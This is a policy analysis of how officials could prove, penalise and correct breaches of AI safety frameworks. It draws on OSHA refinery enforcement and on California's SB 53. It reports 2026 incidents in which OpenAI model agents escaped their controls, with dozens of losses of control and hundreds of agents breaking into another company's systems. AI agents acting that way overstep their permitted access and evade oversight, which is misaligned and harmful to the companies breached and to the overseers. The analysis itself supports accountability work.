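Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The investigation covers incidents resulting from the company's operations and its models, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that Bonta wanted more details about the models' security and risks. Forty-seven days later he sued, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance.

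In the complaint, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. He says it sent him some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Without those details, it is unclear why OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to his office when, according to Xinhua, it had disclosed 27 to the public.

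These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The two totals may also count different things. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden website and hundreds of agents that broke into another company could both count as a loss of control. If the 50 or more undisclosed cases were mostly trivial, OpenAI's silence about them would look more reasonable. Outsiders can't judge without the details of each incident, which Bonta says the company withheld.

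Alabama drafted its August subpoena so that OpenAI could not comply by discussing only Hugging Face. It defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any unauthorised access by an OpenAI model to any device, network, account or database that month (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). It also referred to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, so later edits would not change what the subpoena covered.

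Even a well-drafted subpoena is slow, because the company can object and the state may then have to ask a judge to enforce it. A legislature could instead require every developer to keep a log of the times a model got past its controls, with the date, the model, the systems it reached and how staff stopped it. If a developer did not hand over the log when an official asked for it, the violation would be easy to prove.

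### Reports from employees

Employees can tell officials about breaches that don't appear in any published document. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Since breaking the framework violates the act, an engineer who knows the company skipped a test the framework requires can report it without showing that skipping it was dangerous.

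A large developer must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

The protection against retaliation is fairly strong. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. Under the federal workplace safety law, by contrast, a worker has 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and only the department can bring the case.

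SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover outside testers and contractors, because its definition refers to employees. California's general whistleblower law covers a developer's other employees. The larger weakness is that these protections depend on someone who knows about the breach coming forward. OSHA's inspectors went to several workers and questioned them, so no single operator had to start the complaint. An AI regulator with a similar power could ask three engineers in private whether the company had run the test it reported.

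### Companies that audit themselves

PSM requires a compliance audit every three years. At least one member of the audit team must know the process, but the whole team can be company employees. OSHA's refinery teams asked for the two latest audit reports and proof of the corrections, so they could start with faults the company had already admitted.

At Texas City, BP's auditors found serious faults that managers did not fix. BP then set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel reported in 2007 that the company's audits relied heavily on its own staff and focused more on whether the required systems existed than on how well they worked.

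Errors in safety records can go uncorrected for years. In January 2010, Williams marked the recommendation to lock open the valves at its Geismar plant as "Complete". The entry was wrong, and nobody corrected it before the exchanger burst 41 months later, in June 2013, although at least one three-yearly audit was due in that time.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The EPA has twice tried to bring outsiders into these audits. A 2017 rule under its Risk Management Program would have required a plant to hire a third-party auditor after a reportable accident, but the agency repealed the requirement in 2019. It adopted a similar requirement in 2024, which plants would have to meet by May 2027. In March 2025, under a new administration, the agency said it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and in 2026 it proposed to undo much of the rule. No plant has yet had to hire an auditor under either version.

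The 2024 rule limited the other business an auditor could do with the plant, but the plant would still have chosen and paid the auditor. Research from India suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

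The trial covered 473 plants, and the researchers put about half under a new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

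An AI auditor who depended on developers for work would have a similar reason to be lenient, but the remedy may be harder to copy. Many judgements about AI safeguards have no single right answer, so they are harder to check than the smoke from a chimney, which a technician can measure again. Few organisations can audit a frontier model, and some of them would have worked for the developer before, so a regulator would have little choice when assigning auditors at random.

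Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. SB 53's author dropped that kind of requirement from California's law. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover the people and organisations that do the checking, but neither requires developers to hire them. If Illinois developers choose and pay their auditors, the state could have someone else repeat a sample of the tests, which was the cheapest part of the Gujarat system.

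### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic, on the company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, shows how much an outsider can find with good access. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI could plausibly explain the increase.

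In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

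According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In Anthropic's defence, its estimate of 1.97 was less than two, and it expected the true figure to be lower. Readers of the public report could not weigh that argument, because they did not know how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company had been.

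METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. At 40 hours a week, the work comes to about 1,100 hours, roughly what OSHA spent on each refinery, and METR spent it mostly on one question. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

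Even without a fee, METR depended on the consent of Anthropic, which decided what METR could see and could turn it away next time. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its conclusions depended on them.

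An earlier review gave METR less protection. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer who hopes to publish more cautious.

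METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. It estimated that Anthropic's main measure of capability was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two. An official would therefore have trouble proving that Anthropic passed the threshold in August. A charge that the public report was misleading would be somewhat easier to investigate, though the good-faith exception might defeat it. The attorney general could subpoena the private version and compare it with the public one, and he would know to ask for it because METR was free to publish its disagreement.

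## Proving a breach, penalising it and getting it corrected

An official who can prove a breach still has to decide how many violations to charge, how to grade them and how to make the company fix the problem. These choices can matter more than the maximum penalty in the statute. BP paid OSHA about $85 million in penalties after the Texas City explosion. Most of that was for failing to make corrections it had agreed to, rather than for the conditions OSHA found right after the explosion.

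### Grades and counts

OSHA sets its maximum penalties by the grade of violation. It kept the 2025 amounts for 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from producing the inflation figure that the law requires for an increase (OSHA, 2026).

| Grade | When it applies | Maximum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Death or serious physical harm could well result | $16,550 per violation |
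| Repeat | The employer has broken the same or a similar rule before | $165,514 per violation |
| Wilful | The employer knew of the violation, and intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety | $165,514 per violation |
| Failure to abate | The employer did not correct a cited violation by the set date | $16,550 per day, generally for up to 30 days |

For serious violations, the agency sets a starting penalty between $7,093 and $16,550, based on how severe an injury could be and how likely it is. It then reduces the penalty for factors such as the employer's small size or clean record.

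An employer that leaves a serious violation uncorrected for 30 days can be fined $496,500 (30 × $16,550), three times the maximum for a wilful violation. OSHA can collect this fine without showing what managers were thinking, whereas proving wilfulness usually requires emails, audits or testimony about what they knew. OSHA issued 42% fewer wilful citations from April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024, while inspections fell 20%, according to a senators' letter summarised in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026).

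The number of violations often affects the total penalty more than how serious each one is graded. Under OSHA's *Instance-by-Instance Citation Policy for Serious, Repeat, and Other-Than-Serious Violations* (2024), inspectors may charge each instance separately only if the wording of the rule allows it and no single fix would cure them all. Each untrained worker can count as a violation, because each needs training. Ten workers beside one unprotected roof edge may count as only one violation, because one guardrail would protect all ten. Separate charges also take more work, because OSHA has to prove every part of its case, including the employer's knowledge, for each instance.

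### BP's penalties after Texas City

OSHA issued its citations for the explosion on 22 September 2005, and BP signed a settlement the same day. EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion* (2005) reported 303 wilful violations, two more than the CSB's count. Of these, 167 concerned one type of electrical equipment, which could have ignited flammable vapour. At $70,000 each, the maximum then, those 167 came to $11.7 million, more than half of the fine. BP paid in full without admitting the violations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to pay $21 million in Texas City refinery settlement* (2005).

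OSHA's *Settlement Agreement* also required BP to hire process safety experts, accepted by OSHA, to audit the whole refinery. BP had to carry out all their feasible recommendations, or explain in detail why it would not and how it would protect workers instead. It had 30 days after each report to tell OSHA what it would do. By BP's count, the settlement led to 660 corrections and recommendations over four years (Oil & Gas Journal's *BP settles charges from follow-up probe of Texas City blast* (2012)).

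OSHA went back in May 2009, and the deadline passed on 22 September. Five weeks later the agency proposed penalties of $87,430,000, the largest in its history. OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* breaks down the total:

| Charge | Instances | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to correct: no proper study of pressure relief | 28 | $210,000 | $5,880,000 |
| Failure to correct: automatic safety systems not up to the agreed standard | 242 | $210,000 | $50,820,000 |
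| New wilful violations: faulty pressure relief | 411 | $70,000 | $28,770,000 |
| New wilful violations: no operating limits in procedures | 28 | $70,000 | $1,960,000 |

In its *Notice of Failure to Abate Alleged Violation* (2009), OSHA charged BP for the missing pressure study once for each process unit. Each charge was $210,000, a daily penalty of $7,000 for 30 days. If OSHA had treated the study as one refinery-wide task, the total would have been $210,000 instead of $5.88 million.

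BP said it had believed it was in "full compliance" with the settlement, according to CBS News' *BP Issued $87M Fine for OSHA Violations*. BP contested the violations, the penalties and the new correction dates (EHS Today, *BP Texas City Refinery Contests OSHA Citations*, 2009).

Government lawyers later found that OSHA had double-charged 29 failures to correct, which cut the total by $6.09 million. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay the remaining $50.6 million in full and to set aside at least $500 million for safety at the refinery (US Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010)). Official accounts still refer to 270 failures, but BP paid for 241 (241 × $210,000 = $50.61 million).

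The wilful charges did not hold up as well. The US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* describes a July 2012 settlement of 409 of the 439 charges. OSHA withdrew 110 after BP produced documents showing that the equipment met recognised practice, was out of service or was not subject to the PSM rule. BP accepted 57 as wilful. The two sides regrouped or downgraded most of the rest, and BP paid $13,027,000, less than half of the $28.6 million OSHA had proposed for the 409. The other 30 charges concerned relief valves that exceeded the 3% pressure-loss figure, and OSHA later lost the same dispute in the BP-Husky case.

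### Why the correction agreement was easier to enforce

To penalise BP for a bad relief valve under the original PSM rule, OSHA had to prove every part of an ordinary citation case, including that the valve did not meet recognised practice. For a wilful charge, it also had to prove BP's state of mind. BP could answer each charge with its own engineering records, and it succeeded on a quarter of them.

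The 2005 settlement removed many of these arguments. BP gave up its right to contest the original citations and accepted the corrections as part of a final order. It also agreed that OSHA could charge any missed measure as a failure to correct, and that BP would not oppose a request for a federal appeals court to enforce the settlement. BP kept its other defences, but it could not argue that the measures were optional. OSHA therefore mainly had to show that the settlement required a measure and that BP had missed the deadline for it.

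The settlement also turned voluntary standards into duties. In June 2006 the outside auditor recommended that BP adopt an International Society of Automation standard for safety instrumented systems, the automatic controls that bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. Because BP had promised to carry out all feasible recommendations, OSHA could charge it for not applying the standard. OSHA charged 242 instances, which made up most of the 2009 penalty.

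BP's full payment doesn't prove that the settlement was easier to enforce, because the deal also gave BP new deadlines, which it may have cared about more than the fine. The 2005 wording also had weaknesses. It called for an audit "in accordance with best practices in the industry", so BP could have argued that the study it had done was good enough.

The 2010 agreement was more specific. According to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*, BP had to complete two named kinds of analysis for all the equipment in 28 process units, on a fixed schedule. If an analysis revealed a risk of a catastrophic release, BP had to protect workers immediately, by shutting down the process if necessary. BP had to send OSHA quarterly progress reports, and outside experts checked its work. By July 2012, more than seven years after the explosion, OSHA had verified through inspections that BP had corrected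 all the failures.

A correction agreement covers only the problems it lists. When OSHA inspected BP's refinery near Toledo in 2009, it found that the company had complied with a 2007 settlement there but also found numerous violations that the settlement did not cover, according to the US Department of Labor.

### Delek and the six-month limit

Delek Refining bought a refinery in Tyler, Texas, in April 2005. OSHA inspected it in 2008 and cited Delek for leaving open recommendations from hazard analyses going back to 1994 and for not answering findings from a 2005 compliance audit. OSHRC upheld both charges in 2015, but a federal appeals court overturned them the next year.

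OSHA's six-month deadline runs from "the occurrence of any violation". In *Delek Refining, Limited v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2016), the Fifth Circuit held that an employer breaks the duty to resolve findings "promptly" or "in a timely manner" once, when the time for a prompt response runs out. It rejected OSHA's argument that Delek's violation continued every day that the findings stayed open. On that reading, the court reasoned, OSHA could punish a company for ignoring a recommendation twenty years earlier, and the six-month limit would mean very little.

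The ruling can protect a company that delays for long enough. Suppose a team makes a recommendation on 1 January 2024, and a prompt response means one within a year. OSHA can cite the company only from January to the end of June 2025. If an inspector finds the recommendation still open that August, OSHA can no longer cite the company for the delay, although the hazard may be worse by then. The refinery programme's clearest examples of delay, such as findings from 1996 that were still open in 2002, would be much harder to prosecute in the Fifth Circuit, which covers the refineries of Texas and Louisiana.

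The court left open whether a violation can continue when a company keeps exposing workers to unsafe machines. It distinguished that case from Delek's because an employer may reject a recommendation for good reason, so the rule requires a response but not necessarily a repair. The court also left intact a "discovery rule", under which the six months may start when OSHA finds out, or should have found out, about an uncorrected violation, but OSHA had not relied on that rule. The court upheld a separate $6,300 charge for failing to inspect equipment that kept flammable vapour out of a control room.

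A fixed date in place of "promptly" makes a breach easier to prove but does not solve the time problem, because the clock starts as soon as the company misses the date. The drafter of an AI law or framework could solve it with a duty that recurs:

> On the first day of each month, the developer must send the attorney general a list of every open finding from its outside testers, with the planned date of each fix. The developer must keep the affected model off its public service until it has fixed the finding or recorded its reasons for rejecting it.

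Each missing or incomplete list would be a new violation with its own time limit. The second sentence would create a duty that applies every day and would prohibit the dangerous conduct itself, so it is closer to the unsafe-machine example that the court set aside. It would also be harsh on a developer with a trivial finding, so a real clause would need to exempt minor findings.

Legislators can also allow more time to seek penalties. The Environmental Protection Agency has five years under the Clean Air Act, according to the Louisiana Law Blog, and its chemical accident rules contain duties much like the ones in *Delek*. SB 53's penalty section sets no time limit, so California's general rules would probably give the attorney general one year to seek a penalty, compared with four years under the Unfair Competition Law. A year may be too short when a breach is hidden in a company's internal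 logs.

### What 80 incidents would cost

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation but does not define how to count violations or provide for daily penalties. If a developer skips a promised test and then offers the model for 30 days, a court could find one violation or 30. Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

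In its lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents, California wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants, Xinhua reports. If a court counted exactly 80 losses of control, roughly the number that OpenAI allegedly admitted, and held both defendants responsible for each, the maximum would be:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

The table shows how this total changes with the method of counting, and what the same counts would come to under the two AI laws. Each count is treated as a violation, which is doubtful under SB 53, and both AI columns are for a single liable developer. The Illinois column is only for comparison, since developers there do not need a framework until 2028.

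| What counts as one violation | Unfair Competition Law, two defendants | SB 53 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole course of conduct | $5,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each of 80 incidents | $400,000 | $80 million | $238 million |
| Each of the 700 agents in the July attack | $3.5 million | $700 million | $2.1 billion |

The Illinois figure for 80 incidents is $238 million ($1 million plus 79 × $3 million), which assumes the higher rate applies to later violations in the same lawsuit. If the higher rate applies only after an earlier judgment, the figure would be $80 million.

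OSHA's approach would probably produce a count of between one and 80 violations. If a single misconfigured gateway let the agents out every time, one repair would fix the cause of every incident, and OSHA's policy would suggest counting a single violation. If the agents escaped in a dozen different ways, the count would be about a dozen.

California could also count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If OpenAI had sent a misleading description of its safeguards to 100,000 customers, and a court counted each copy against both defendants, the maximum would be $500 million. Violations are harder to count when the statement is a public web post, and judges can reduce a total that is out of proportion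 to the wrong.

Counting incidents also penalises developers who look for them. A company with good monitoring might log 80 escapes, while a careless rival notices five and faces a sixteenth of the penalty. An AI law could avoid this by counting each failed safeguard once and adding a separate penalty for every incident the company knew about but did not report.

### Fines compared with revenue and court orders

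A company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns $1 million in about 17 hours, and $80 million would be 16% of its yearly revenue. OpenAI said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate it earns $400,000 in about ten minutes, $1 million in 26 minutes and $80 million in a day and a half. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so it grows with the company and would be $600 million at $20 billion of revenue.

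BP's fines were small too, totalling $85 million, well under a thousandth of a single year's sales. The corrections cost more, since in 2010 BP had to set aside nearly ten times as much for safety as it paid in that year's penalty.

A court order of the kind Bonta wants against OpenAI could likewise cost an AI developer more than a fine, and he is also asking for any profits from the company's allegedly risky practices, according to Boone. If an order delayed a model by one month, and that model would have brought in a tenth of $20 billion in annual revenue, the company would forgo about $167 million, more than 400 times the $400,000 in penalties. Some of that income might only arrive later, but the company could also lose customers because of the delay.

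An order also needs a penalty for disobedience. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company that intentionally violates an injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. That comes to at most about $2.2 million a year for one breach, which a large developer could easily afford. A judge can also hold the company in contempt, but will want a precise order first, as the FTC found in *LabMD*.

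California could use the BP agreements as a model for a settlement with OpenAI. The company would accept an outside expert, approved by the state, who would look for every route by which a model under test could reach the internet. OpenAI would have to close each route by a deadline and send the state proof. For each route still open after its deadline, it would owe an agreed daily sum, without any new argument over whether its safeguards had been reasonable. At $100,000 a day per route, ten open routes would cost the company $30 million in 30 days.

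The deadlines would have to be much shorter than BP's. BP had four years to make its corrections and needed almost three more to finish. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its highest risk rating less than four weeks after it first suspected this.

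## Controlling changes to the plan

The attorney general can penalise a developer only for breaking the plan that was in force at the time, so a developer that expects to miss a commitment can rewrite the commitment first. OSHA requires a chemical plant to study a change before making it, but its rules apply more to the plant's equipment than to its safety programme. SB 53 covers changes to the plan, but the company only has to publish and explain them, and it can do so after making them.

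### Management of change in a chemical plant

PSM's management-of-change element requires a written procedure for changes to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to any facilities that affect it. Like-for-like replacements are exempt. Suppose a refinery wants to push more oil through a unit. Before it does so, its procedure must cover five subjects, which the US Department of Energy's *Management of Change* (2004) reproduces from the rule:

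1. The technical basis, such as why the pumps and pipes can carry the extra flow.
2. The effect on safety and health, such as whether the relief valves are still large enough.
3. Any changes to the operating procedures.
4. How long the change will last.
5. Who has to authorise it.

The refinery must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed unit starts up, and update its diagrams, limits and procedures. An inspector can use dates to check the order of events, which is how investigators could tell that Williams had started its Geismar review too late.

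OSHA requires the review even if a change is temporary or turns out not to affect safety. An inspector who finds that a plant skipped a review therefore does not have to show that the change affected safety.

At least every five years, a team must also update the hazard analysis and confirm that it matches the current process. OSHA expects the team to consider increases in flow since the last analysis, which can catch changes that looked harmless one at a time. Five successive 4% increases raise the flow by about 22%, which may be too much for a relief valve that passed each review.

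These rules cover only part of the safety programme. A plant that lengthens a test interval in a maintenance procedure may need a review, because the rules cover procedures. But it can usually shorten its audit checklist, or give managers longer to answer findings, without a review. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, describes a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts need a review only as they relate to the process and its equipment, procedures or facilities. After the Texas City explosion, the CSB had asked OSHA for a rule on organisational changes, such as BP's cuts to its training staff.

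A plant that weakens its safety programme must still follow the rest of PSM and the published engineering codes, but SB 53 sets no comparable minimum for an AI developer. An AI law that copied only this PSM element would cover engineers who loosened a filter just before release, but not executives who deleted the promise to test that filter from the company's plan.

### SB 53's rule on changes

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's approval and does not have to assess how the change affects safety. It can remove any commitment as long as the framework still describes its approach to the ten required subjects.

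California gives companies 30 days after changing a plan to publish the new version, so the plan on a company's website can be out of date for a month. A company accused of breaking the published plan could produce minutes showing that its board had already amended it. The Legislature did not specify which version applies in the meantime. It also did not require companies to keep old versions available, although Anthropic does so voluntarily and marks the differences between most of them.

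The act does not define "material" either, and a company can describe the same change in different ways. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its updates page that the edits did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it also described them as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

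The company's justification for an amendment is the most useful material for an enforcer. It does not have to be persuasive, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to it. If a company wrote that it had dropped a test because the test was obsolete, and its emails showed that the test was only late, the attorney general could sue over the false explanation even though the amendment was lawful.

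### What companies changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary plan it has published since 2023, seven times between March 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026. The table lists the changes that matter most for enforcement, drawn from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and from OpenAI's own documents.

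| Date | Plan | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added thresholds, but dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Stopped tracking persuasion, and allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | A sharper focus on specific risks, and a fast-changing field |
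| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must withstand | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from large numbers of users |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Replaced its commitment to pause with narrower conditional ones, and added regular risk reports | Unclear thresholds, slow government action, and safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone |
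| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrowed the AI research threshold, and guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive to share widely |

A company can amend a commitment just before it takes effect. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying it to a model. The timing does not prove that Anthropic would have missed the old standard, and the company's argument about users is reasonable. But after the change, an official could not have penalised Anthropic for weak protection against a skilled employee, even if the plan had been legally binding.

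#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model but cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

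Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. An official trying to prove a breach would have to show what the company knew about its rivals' unreleased models. Other commitments in the policy are easier to check, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months and hiring a third party about once a year to review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

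In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. It also cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

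SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its voluntary policy. Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law's requirements, so the rewrite did not in itself change its SB 53 plan. Even if it had, Anthropic would have met the law's rule on changes, because it published the new version and its reasons on the day that version took effect.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

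OpenAI's 2025 revision includes an exception under which it "may adjust" its safeguard requirements without amending the plan if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. An official could easily check for the public admission, but the other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement.

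Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the plan's change log was incomplete, so an official would need to compare the old and new versions line by line. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the plan's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

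In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again to cover training as well as release. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already introduced stricter controls on experiments, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) raised the question of whether the next version would make them permanent. The rewrite could strengthen the framework, which is a reason not to make every amendment difficult.

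Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025. The February version presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and made their adoption depend partly on whether other companies did the same. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a kind of risk that OpenAI had just stopped tracking.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reported. The text of Anthropic's plan clearly supports this conclusion, but the evidence from OpenAI's plans is more mixed. OpenAI's 2023 plan allowed further development only if a model's risk, after safeguards, was High or lower. Its 2025 plan lifts the halt on developing a Critical model once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards,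 but it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

### Flexibility and the duty to follow the plan

Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chatbots, and by 2026 they could run code and use computers for long periods. A plan that nobody could change would hold companies to outdated tests. If plans were hard to amend, companies might also promise less in the first place. Several of Anthropic's amendments strengthened its policy. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

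If a company can delete a commitment the day before breaking it, a duty to follow the plan constrains only companies that don't make the change in time. The duty then fails when a safeguard is expensive or a rival is ahead, which is when outsiders most need to be able to enforce it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard its 2026 rewrite of the policy as a broken commitment. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, but it acknowledges that the earlier version committed it to reducing risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did.

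Both sides could cite a small breach that Anthropic disclosed in 2024. The company had finished a set of evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible. But doubling the interval also makes another breach much less likely, whether or not the tests improve.

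Anthropic has proposed a sensible test for such cases. Its policy includes a promise to try not to make the goals in its safety roadmap, a separate document, less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". A law could let companies change a term but require each justification to state whether the company was on course to meet the old one, with a false answer treated as a misleading statement.

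### Amendment rules compared on one release

Any rule that treats weaker terms differently needs a way to identify them. A workable test is whether some conduct would have broken the old text but complies with the new one. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders counts as weaker under this test, but its new power for the Trust does not. An amendment that both adds and removes duties would count as weaker only where it removes them.

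Suppose a developer promises in its plan that an outside laboratory will test every model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. It begins training a model on 1 February 2027 and plans to release it on 10 May. On 20 April the laboratory warns that it can't finish until 30 June. On 3 May the developer's board changes the promise to "internal or external testing", and the developer's own staff run the test.

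Under SB 53, the release on 10 May would comply with the amended plan, and the company would have until 2 June to publish the amendment. Its transparency report, due by the release date, would have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. For up to 23 days, the report could therefore show that no outside testing was done while the published plan still promised it. The table shows how other rules would change the result.

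| Rule | Earliest release without the laboratory's test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish within 30 days (SB 53) | 3 May | Release on 10 May |
| 14 days' notice of any amendment | 17 May | Release a week late, untested by outsiders |
| 90-day delay before a weaker term takes effect | 1 August | Wait for the laboratory |
| Old version governs models already in training | Never for this model | Wait for the laboratory |
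| Regulator's consent, with a decision in 60 days | 2 July, if it agrees | Wait for the laboratory |

Advance notice lets officials and the public object, but the company can ignore their objections. Anthropic already promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, which would have made no difference here. A delay changes the company's decision only if it lasts longer than the safeguard it protects. The laboratory needed 71 days from its warning, so changing the plan would still have been worthwhile after a two-week wait but not after a 90-day one.

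A developer can also avoid the delay by amending its plan early. If the developer had foreseen the problem and amended its plan on 1 February, the 90 days would have ended on 2 May and the release would have been lawful. Applying the old version to models already in training has the same weakness, because a company can amend its plan the day before training starts. Both rules stop only last-minute changes, though they do make the company announce its intentions months ahead.

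The old-version rule would also keep several versions of a plan in force at once. Anthropic had five versions in force between February and July 2026, so an official would need to know when each model's training began. A developer could also claim that a retrained model was new. The law could prevent that by applying the old version to any model built from weights that existed when the plan was amended.

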